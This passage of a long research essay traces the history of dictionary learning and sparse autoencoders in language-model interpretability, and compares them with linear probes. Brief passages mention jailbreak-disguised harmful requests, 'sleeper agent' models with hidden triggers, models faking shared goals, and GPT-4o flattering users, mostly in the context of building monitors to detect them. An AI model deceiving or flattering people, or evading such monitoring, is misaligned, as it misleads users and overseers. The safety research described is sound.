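### Was it disentanglement under another name?

Casper, who had criticised circuit research for its toy tasks, also argued in 2023 that research on polysemantic neurons and superposition had largely renamed an existing subject, disentanglement. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had argued in 2012 that networks should "disentangle the factors of variation" in their data. In a model of faces, for example, one number might control the lighting and another the angle of the head. Casper thought the new vocabulary had cut safety researchers off from the large literature that followed, and from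 useful methods for training models with less polysemantic neurons. He accepted that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier work much more thoroughly than *Zoom In* had.

Some safety researchers replied that restating an old problem can be valuable, and that groups in the same field often use different terms. Casper told one of them that he was complaining less about citations than about needless isolation, and that the different terms had confused him too. That researcher then said Casper's case would be stronger if he could name a specific result that the newcomers had claimed as new but someone else had already published.

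Elhage and colleagues had given a more technical answer the year before. Disentanglement researchers usually assume that a few important factors explain the data, and they try to give each factor its own axis. Superposition concerns many rare features, and might be one reason disentanglement is so hard.

Casper was right that both groups were studying neurons that mix several properties. But a representation can be entangled even when it has no more features than dimensions. If two features in two dimensions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both features, and rotating the axes gives each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do this for five features in two dimensions. The charge of renaming an existing idea therefore applies well to polysemantic neurons and poorly to the 2022 theory of superposition. Arora's paper is a closer precedent for superposition than the disentanglement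 literature is.

### Features that are not lines

Later research has weakened the assumption that every feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes days of the week and months of the year as circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. The paper does not dispute that an activation is a sum of a few features. Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in the size of a vector instead of its direction.

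Other apparent exceptions depend on how researchers define the feature. A small GPT-style model trained on records of the board game Othello represented the board linearly, but in terms of the current player's and opponent's pieces rather than black and white. It first seemed to lack a linear representation because linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate. Linear probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's were 99% accurate.

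This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Its strong form, that all features are directions, is "almost certainly false" for transformers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported but rules out very little. Lee and colleagues argue that a linearity claim is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

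A method that assumes each feature is a single direction might find seven separate features for the days of the week and miss the circle that puts them in order.

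## Dictionary learning on language models before and after 2022

If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a list of its neurons will leave some out, and a probe will find only those that someone has already labelled. Dictionary learning looks for feature directions without labels, using only the activations. Academics applied it to BERT in March 2021, and safety-motivated researchers made it one of their main tools after 2022. Of all the methods, it gives the most direct test of whether academic NLP needed those researchers.

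### How dictionary learning works

The method is older than either group. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a form of it, sparse coding, to explain how the brain's visual system might represent natural images. Applied to a language model, it assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions:

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the directions, which together form the dictionary. The vector $\alpha$ gives the strength of each direction. Its entries are never negative, and nearly all are zero. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is small noise. The dictionary usually has more directions than $x$ has dimensions.

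Both $\Phi$ and $\alpha$ are unknown at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them. With the dictionary fixed, it chooses the strengths that minimise

$$\|x - \Phi\alpha\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

and then it adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of the strengths to zero.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The algorithm could reproduce the activation exactly with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so using only the third direction gives a lower penalty.

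Classic algorithms find the strengths by repeated small corrections, often hundreds for each activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to estimate them in one step:

$$\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \Phi\alpha + c$$

Training adjusts both matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and the L1 penalty low. The shortcut loses some accuracy. If the autoencoder only took the dot product of (1.2, 1.6) with each direction in the example, it would get 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and all three features would be active. It can learn weights and thresholds that suppress the first two, but no choice of them separates these three directions correctly at every strength.

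### Word vectors, 2015 to 2019

NLP researchers first used these methods on word vectors. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists several such papers as forerunners. Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors in 2015, and Arora and colleagues applied it to word senses in 2016. In 2018 Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues used dictionary learning in 2019.

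Neither dictionary learning nor its autoencoder version was new to NLP when safety-motivated researchers adopted them. Zhang's co-authors included Yubei Chen and Olshausen, who went on to work on transformers.

### One dictionary for all of BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that most probing tasks were too simple and that it was hard to tell from them where in the network a model had learned something. Probes could also only confirm structure that researchers already expected, and dictionary learning avoided that limit. The paper appeared seven months before Olah asked for such methods in the Open Philanthropy call for proposals.

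They collected activations from all 12 layers of BERT-base and learned a single dictionary for all of them. They reasoned that each layer adds to a running vector, so a direction added by an early layer should still be present in later ones. At each training step, they took 200 activations, used an iterative algorithm called FISTA to find how strongly each dictionary direction was present in each activation, and updated the dictionary once. They gave common words less weight so that words like "the" would not dominate. The 200,000 steps, which covered at most 40 million activations, took about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

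Yun and colleagues called the resulting directions transformer factors. They averaged each factor's 1,000 largest activations at every layer to see where it mattered, then read the passages that activated it most. They sorted the factors into three levels.

Low-level factors peaked in the early layers and mostly separated word senses. At the input, factor 30 responded to "left" in every sense. By layer 4 its strongest examples were all the verb, as in "he left". Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, where people have tagged every word's part of speech:

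| Method for deciding whether "left" is a verb | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part-of-speech tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Factor 30 alone, layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

A lead of 0.2 points on one word means little, and the factor's score came from a small classifier trained with labels. But that classifier's only input was one number, and dictionary learning had found the direction without labels.

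Mid-level factors responded to patterns in phrases and sentences, including some that linguists would not have thought to label. One responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its top 200 passages fitted that pattern at layer 4 or 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responded to strings of adjectives. Its strength was 9.5 on a phrase from a music review, 9.2 when Yun and colleagues changed the adjectives, 8.2 when they used negative ones, and 0 on an unrelated sentence.

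High-level factors depended on longer stretches of text. Factor 322 responded to the opening of a biography. Factor 297 responded to any repeated text, and its top examples included a song title that appeared twice. The BERT paper reported this nine months before Anthropic described induction heads. It found a direction that marks repetition but did not identify the heads that produce it, and it left the role of attention to future work.

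These tests altered the text and recorded how a factor inside BERT responded. None of them changed the factor and measured the effect on BERT's predictions, so they had the same weakness as probes. Vig, Geiger and Elazar had all already published ways to intervene on activations the year before.

It is also unclear whether the dictionary had more directions than BERT's 768 dimensions. Yun and colleagues wrote that a dictionary typically does, but did not give the size of theirs. Bricken and colleagues call it undercomplete, meaning that it had fewer. The paper's online browser numbers its factors from 0 to 531, which is consistent with this, though it may show only some of them. If the dictionary was undercomplete, the paper is a precedent for finding unlabelled features in a transformer, but not for showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions. The phrase "linear superposition"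 in its title is used in the weaker sense of a sum, which does not require more features than dimensions.

The paper's independence is much clearer. Its four authors worked at Facebook AI Research, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University. One of Olshausen's affiliations was Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, which has no connection with the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Yun and colleagues presented a version at an NLP workshop in June 2021, and its acknowledgements name no funder. The paper cites work on word vectors, probing studies and the survey of BERTology, but not *Zoom In* or anything else from the Circuits thread.

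### Dictionary learning after *Toy Models of Superposition*

The second wave grew out of research on superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested dictionary learning as one possible way to recover features. The AI safety company Conjecture tried this within three months and reported the results in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022), by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge.

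They first made artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the original directions. It did so across a nearly tenfold range of sparsity penalties and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The true directions in a real model are unknown, so they looked for indirect signs of success, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes agreed. They tried this on a small six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia, but the results looked too different from those on artificial activations to be conclusive.

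Conjecture published early so that others could build on the result. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* repeated the artificial experiment and released code for it, because the original code was proprietary. It also mentions replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in small transformers* then found that dictionaries of different sizes did agree in one layer of a very small language model.

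Two larger papers followed in September and October 2023. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic) and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI), both much larger still, applied the method to commercial models.

| Work | Model | Directions in the dictionary | Training | Evaluation | Causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, March 2021 | BERT-base, all 12 layers together | Not stated | FISTA, up to 40 million activations | Reading top examples; one test against labels | None |
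| Conjecture, December 2022 | Artificial data; small six-layer transformer | Varied; twice the dimensions in the main artificial test | SAE | Match with known directions | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Varied; twice the dimensions in the main comparison | SAE | Automated scores | Patching and removing features |
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | SAE, 8 billion activations | Reading examples; comparing two models | Removing features or fixing them at a high value |
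| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, one middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | SAE | Reading examples; automated scores | Fixing features at chosen values |
| Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Up to 16 million | SAE that keeps only the strongest few features | Reconstruction, probes, automated explanations | Removing features |

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues were clearly motivated by safety in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They worked at organisations including MATS and Apollo Research, and their introduction cites the risk that AI systems might deceive people. To score thousands of features, they had a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict when the feature would be active. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity.

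On average, the features scored higher than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Individual scores varied widely. The first five features from one layer, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

To test for causal effects, Cunningham and colleagues returned to the indirect-object task. They ran a model on two sentences that differed in one name and copied the strengths of selected dictionary features from one run to the other. Moving the model's predictions to the new name took fewer changes with these features than with directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds at most one direction per dimension. They describe the test as a form of mediation analysis and cite Vig's team. Academics had both learned dictionaries and activation patching by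 March 2021, but nobody combined them for more than two years.

### Why Anthropic chose a weaker algorithm

Before committing to dictionary learning, Anthropic also tried to train models with no superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training pushes the neuron toward having two meanings.

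They then tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms and chose the sparse autoencoder, partly because it could handle 8 billion activations, at least 200 times as many as the BERT paper had used. They were also concerned that an iterative algorithm might be too powerful, recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot extract. An autoencoder has roughly the same structure as a feed-forward layer, so if it can separate two features, the model probably can too. This argument is close to the old one for linear probes and has the same limitation. It would also count against FISTA, which is iterative.

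Bricken and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model used the features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and fixing it at its highest value changed what the model wrote. No neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91). Across all the features in one dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

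They chose easily checked features for these detailed tests, so the Arabic example is not typical. The causal tests still matter, because an autoencoder is trained on activations alone and might find structure in the text that the model does not use. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that common quality measures were broadly similar for trained and random models. Probing researchers had found the same problem with untrained networks in 2019.

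The advance to 34 million directions in May 2024 came mostly from scale. It required computing power and access to a commercial model's internals, which academics did not have. It also extended dictionary learning to a frontier model, a little over three years after the paper on its use on BERT.

A related tool, the transcoder, takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output through a few active features. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point, but a transcoder also approximates the computation between two points, which makes circuits easier to trace. The attribution graphs Anthropic published in 2025 used transcoders that write to several later layers. Barez and colleagues also discuss crosscoders, which are used to find features shared between layers. Yun had a similar aim in using a single dictionary for all of BERT, but assumed that a feature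 keeps the same direction in every layer.

### What became of the 2021 paper

The later papers acknowledge the BERT paper only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues write that their approach builds on Conjecture's and is "also similar to" the BERT paper's. Bricken and colleagues give the BERT paper one sentence in their review of related work, and credit Conjecture with focusing on dictionary learning and the autoencoder in particular. They mistakenly describe Conjecture's six-layer transformer as having one layer, which is a reason for some caution about their word "undercomplete".

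Synced (2021), an AI news site, covered the BERT paper on 5 April under LeCun's name, and a Packt textbook for programmers has a section on it, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. Both presented it as a way to visualise transformers, as the paper itself did. There is much less evidence of research that built on it. In their review, Bricken and colleagues name no other use of dictionary learning on a transformer before *Toy Models of Superposition*. In the ACL's archive, the page for the first author, *Zeyu Yun*, lists only this paper, though the archive leaves out most machine-learning conferences.

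The clearest case of reuse is *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a post by credwood, who was following Anthropic's research. Before Anthropic had published results on anything but toy models, credwood adapted the BERT code to GPT-style models but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for GPT. In the post, credwood described the paper behind that code as the most promising work so far in mechanistic interpretability.

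That obstacle would not have stopped a university laboratory, since the work needed only two days on a gaming card. Academics also had the mathematics, the code and the causal methods, but they seem to have lacked a reason to think dictionary learning was important. The BERT paper offered it as a supplement to probes, and a field with plenty of labelled data could manage without that supplement. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave a reason to expect that neurons would always be the wrong units, which made finding the right ones an urgent problem for anyone who wanted to reverse-engineer a model. Conjecture opened its report with that problem and took its method from the older literature on sparse coding, including Olshausen's work.

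Academics had stated the idea by 2015 and shown it on a real language model in March 2021, but they had not made it a research programme. A research programme, as the stages of arrival define it, requires three groups with no authors in common. Conjecture and Cunningham's team count as one group because Sharkey was an author in both. Anthropic was the second, and the third was probably the partly safety-funded group behind *Sparse Feature Circuits* in March 2024.

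However, the neglect is easy to exaggerate. Only 21 months passed between the dictionary learning paper on BERT and Conjecture's report, after which any return to the idea would have been influenced by the newcomers. That gap was not unusual, since academic papers on dictionary learning for language had appeared in 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019 and 2021. At that pace, another would have been expected in 2022 or 2023, though a paper every year or two is still far fewer than the dozens that followed Anthropic's paper.

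## How features and circuits have compared with probes since 2025

In January 2025, researchers began testing sparse autoencoders against older methods that need less compute, using tasks with measurable outcomes. Academics did little with dictionary learning after 2021, but if probes work as well as sparse autoencoders, the delay in developing the newer method matters little.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

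*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks. The team included Manning, who had helped design the structural probe, and Geiger and Potts, who had developed causal abstraction. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

AxBench took its concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE features in Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. The test texts included difficult negatives, which used a related word in another sense.

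In the detection task, each method scored how strongly a text expressed the concept. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, most methods added a direction to the model's activations while it answered an ordinary instruction. Another language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$), which combine into

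$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. These are averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
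| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAEs scored poorly at detecting concepts mostly because of how their features were labelled. The automatic descriptions were often shallow or wrong, so the feature whose description matched a concept was not always the right one. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the feature instead, it detected concepts almost as well as a probe, but steering did not improve.

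Word counts did nearly as well as the best methods, so the detection task depended largely on vocabulary. The probe's score of 0.940 is therefore weak evidence of what the Gemma models represented.

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, where it did worse than even the SAEs. A direction that detects a property well can steer badly because it may also cancel out unrelated properties. For example, if plural nouns add (1, 0) to an activation and an unrelated property adds a varying amount of (1, 1), a probe can isolate "plural" perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. Its direction is then (1, −1), but adding that to an activation also lowers the second number, which plural nouns don't do. The difference between the average activations for plural and other nouns would be close to (1, 0), and that method steered better than the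 probe.

### Choosing better features

Two teams replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong SAE features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. When they strongly amplified an early-layer feature that responded to "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a feature for "hair" in a later layer by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

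To find features of the second type, they used the logit lens to list the 20 words that each feature most promotes. They then amplified each feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the top word on its list became. Features with a large effect were mostly in the later layers.

| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
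| SAE, Arad's run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad's run, features with the largest effects | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold. But at layer 31, about three-quarters of the gain was present before they filtered the features, perhaps because they set the steering strength differently. Filtering out features also removes concepts from the average, so the filtered average probably covers an easier set of concepts than the LoRA and prompting scores do.

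Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched features to tags, kept the 50 best matches, and steered with those. On several forums the results were about as good as AxBench's figure for LoRA, although prompting still did better. This shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for whatever concept a user wants.

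Both repairs bring SAEs closer to probes. Jørgensen and Hansen treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown, and needed labelled data to supply them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. It uses similarity to a probe's direction to find other features that steer comparably well.

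### Probing with sparse features

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe trained on a few of those features should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than one trained on the raw activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, the SAE probe was a linear classifier trained on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

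They then tested whether a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score for each task would get better test scores by adding SAE probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with ordinary probes, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

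A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024. It used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they adopted Anthropic's method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets instead of 2.2%. They then gave the ordinary probes a comparable improvement by letting them learn which tokens to weight, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage came from a weak baseline.

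These researchers were not hostile to SAEs. Their project was part of MATS, the safety training programme, and Neel Nanda was its senior author. The researchers acknowledged that probing is an imperfect test, since even a model's true features might give only a small advantage over raw activations.

### Harmful requests and DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included Nanda, published a negative result on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also made some dangerous-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the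 training data.

A linear probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Extra SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. On the new data, linear probes trained on SAE reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. But the team could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the model's concepts or whether "harmful intent" mixes too many concepts for a short list to capture.

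Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research because of this result combined with AxBench, the 113 probing tasks and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove knowledge from a model. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but kept them as a tool. Their new priorities included comparing models with one another and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

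They were also surprised by how well the linear probe worked, and expected such probes to be useful for monitoring the most capable models with little compute. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already used probes to catch "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research later found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Linear probes, which academics had been training on model activations since 2016, were the most effective tool in these tests for detecting dangers that researchers can name and illustrate with examples.

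### Changing one concept at a time

A feature that tracks only the past tense might still change other things when someone amplifies it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested for this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together to see when a method stopped separating them. They used about 382,000 training sentences and two small language models.

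For each concept, they found the single feature or probe output that correlated with it most strongly. Probes had clearly higher correlations than SAE features, except when two concepts almost always occurred together. Most SAE features responded to only one of the labelled concepts, but the concepts were spread across multiple features, and a classifier generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept.

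Steering the top feature for one concept often changed several others, even though the effects of different features rarely interacted. A clean correlation between a feature and a concept therefore did not reliably predict what an intervention would do. Elazar's team reached a similar conclusion about BERT in 2020, when they found that probe accuracy hardly predicted the damage from removing a property.

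Mueller and colleagues presented this work at the main ACL conference in July 2026. They drew their measures from research on disentanglement, which Casper had accused safety researchers of ignoring.

### How much these tests owe to BERT-era controls

None of the main comparisons used Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels. The closest test was in the 113-task study, where the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random but scored the probes against correct labels. This measures resistance to label errors rather than the ability to memorise.

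Other checks partly served the same purpose. DeepMind's probe could not have reached 0.999 on new jailbreaks by memorising the old ones. AxBench used word counts as a baseline, much as untrained networks had been used in 2019. Mueller and colleagues included an SAE with random weights and checked that each probe did no better than chance on the concepts it was not trained to detect.

Steering also tests whether a direction affects the output. Jørgensen and Hansen gave this as a reason to prefer steering, citing the 2021 study of misleading BERT neurons.

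Safety monitoring depends less on some of these controls than linguistics does. A linguist who probes for syntax wants to find out what the model has learned, whereas a monitor for harmful requests can rely on any pattern that reliably predicts them, even one the model doesn't use. The main risk is that the pattern will fail on new kinds of requests, so testing on unfamiliar data is more useful than testing with random labels.

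### Finding what nobody had labelled

All of these tests began with a named concept, which favours probes. They do not measure how well SAEs find features that nobody had thought to name.

The clearest successes of this kind involved finding flaws in data. When DeepMind's team looked at which SAE features best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, one of the strongest seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and other formatting differences before training their final probes, so the linear probe's excellent score was partly due to the SAE.

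Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature kept responding to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe. However, an ordinary probe had also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, both methods showed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space.

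The ordinary probe could match these discoveries once the researchers knew to look for them. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, without reading through the data by hand. They thought SAEs were most promising for debugging puzzling behaviour, and also saw potential in using them to audit models.

There are examples inside models too, such as the gender features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the Texas step in Anthropic's attribution graph. A probe could have found either one, but only if someone had guessed what to look for, which would have been easy. Feature and circuit methods would be much more valuable, and harder to replace with probes, if they found a hidden objective that nobody suspected.

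Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. This is a good answer to the complaint that benchmarks are unfair to SAEs, since it accepts that each failure might reflect a badly chosen task. Most of the successes the researchers knew of involved narrow or artificial settings, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code.

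### The dispute over usefulness

DeepMind's team contrasted two aims. The ambitious aim is to find the true units of a model's computation and use them to reverse-engineer the model. The pragmatic aim is to build tools that help with a practical task, even if the understanding behind them is incomplete. The team thought current SAEs were far from achieving the ambitious aim and doubted that a single set of true concepts exists. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that he hoped for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

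The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the ambitious aim altogether in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a paragraph-long explanation that a person can hold in mind cannot fully capture an advanced model's terabytes of weights, since otherwise the model could have been far smaller. In their view, such a summary must leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

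This is a strong argument against brief explanations of a whole model, but a weaker one against explanations of a single behaviour. Describing GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects does not imply that the model's other heads are unnecessary. The point about rare cases still applies to this circuit, because it did badly on the worst cases Wang's team could find.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed a decade of disappointments. Some are relevant. For example, DeepMind researchers in a 2023 study spent months on one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed. But the list also includes saliency maps, which Olah never counted as mechanistic.

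They recommended representation engineering, which looks for high-level properties such as honesty in patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, which, like probing, starts from a chosen concept. AxBench tested one of its methods, linear artificial tomography. It scored 0.712 on detection, about the same as the SAEs, and 0.127 on steering, which was worse than the SAEs. AxBench therefore gives little reason to prefer that method.

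Three months later, Potts (2025) defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also listed practical benefits, including a better design for an alternative to the transformer that came from the discovery of induction heads, and other improvements that came from studies of attention sinks. But his definition of interpretability is broad and includes informal analysis by engineers whose main aim was a better model, so the list supports studying models' internals in general more than it supports any particular method.

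On safety, Potts conceded most of the sceptics' case, writing "I still don't have a success story to point to". When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knows. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to fail as the stakes rose.

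In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most important failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation could give developers false confidence.

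## Would academic NLP have arrived, and how much later?

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers' goals and methods for language models were "a direct continuation of the existing field", but they also credit the newcomers with the field's new popularity. If both claims are true, academic NLP would have had most of the ideas anyway, but far fewer people would have worked on them.

### Reasons to expect it soon

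The case for a short delay starts from the precedents. By December 2021, academics with no safety funding had swapped activations in BERT and GPT-2, described a circuit in an LSTM, recovered overlapping senses from word vectors, and learned a dictionary of directions for BERT. But these precedents show only that someone had the ideas, not that the field was about to adopt them. Two of the newcomers' results also had no full precedent: the theory of when a layer should use superposition, and the tracing of one attention head's output into another head in a trained transformer.

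The field was growing too. ACL's interpretability track opened in 2020 with 95 submissions and accepted 29 of them, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). Its acceptance rate was 30.5%, against 25.2% for the whole conference. Both rates leave out papers that authors withdrew or organisers rejected without review. Counting those papers lowers the conference rate to 22.7%. The ACL Anthology's *BlackboxNLP* page lists 29 papers in the workshop's 2019 proceedings, 33 in 2020, 44 in 2021 and 38 in 2022.

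*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track it compared. A forum post, *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), puts the subject at 6.4% of ACL's main conference in 2025. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) put the main conference at 1,699 papers, so that share would be about 109 papers, nearly four times as many as at ACL in 2020.

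Only the figures up to 2021 are safe to use here, since the newcomers may have drawn people to the subject afterwards. The newcomers mostly avoided ACL venues, though, so NLP researchers probably wrote most of the extra papers. A bigger problem is that Mosbach and colleagues count any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour or inner workings, including studies done without looking inside the model. The number of such papers could double without the field getting any closer to finding a circuit.

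They also examined the subfield's influence, using a citation graph of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations came from outside the subfield, and 60% of the outsiders surveyed said that interpretability work gave them research ideas. A subfield with this much outside use was unlikely to die out for lack of safety funding. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield showed no strong influence from any interpretability paper.

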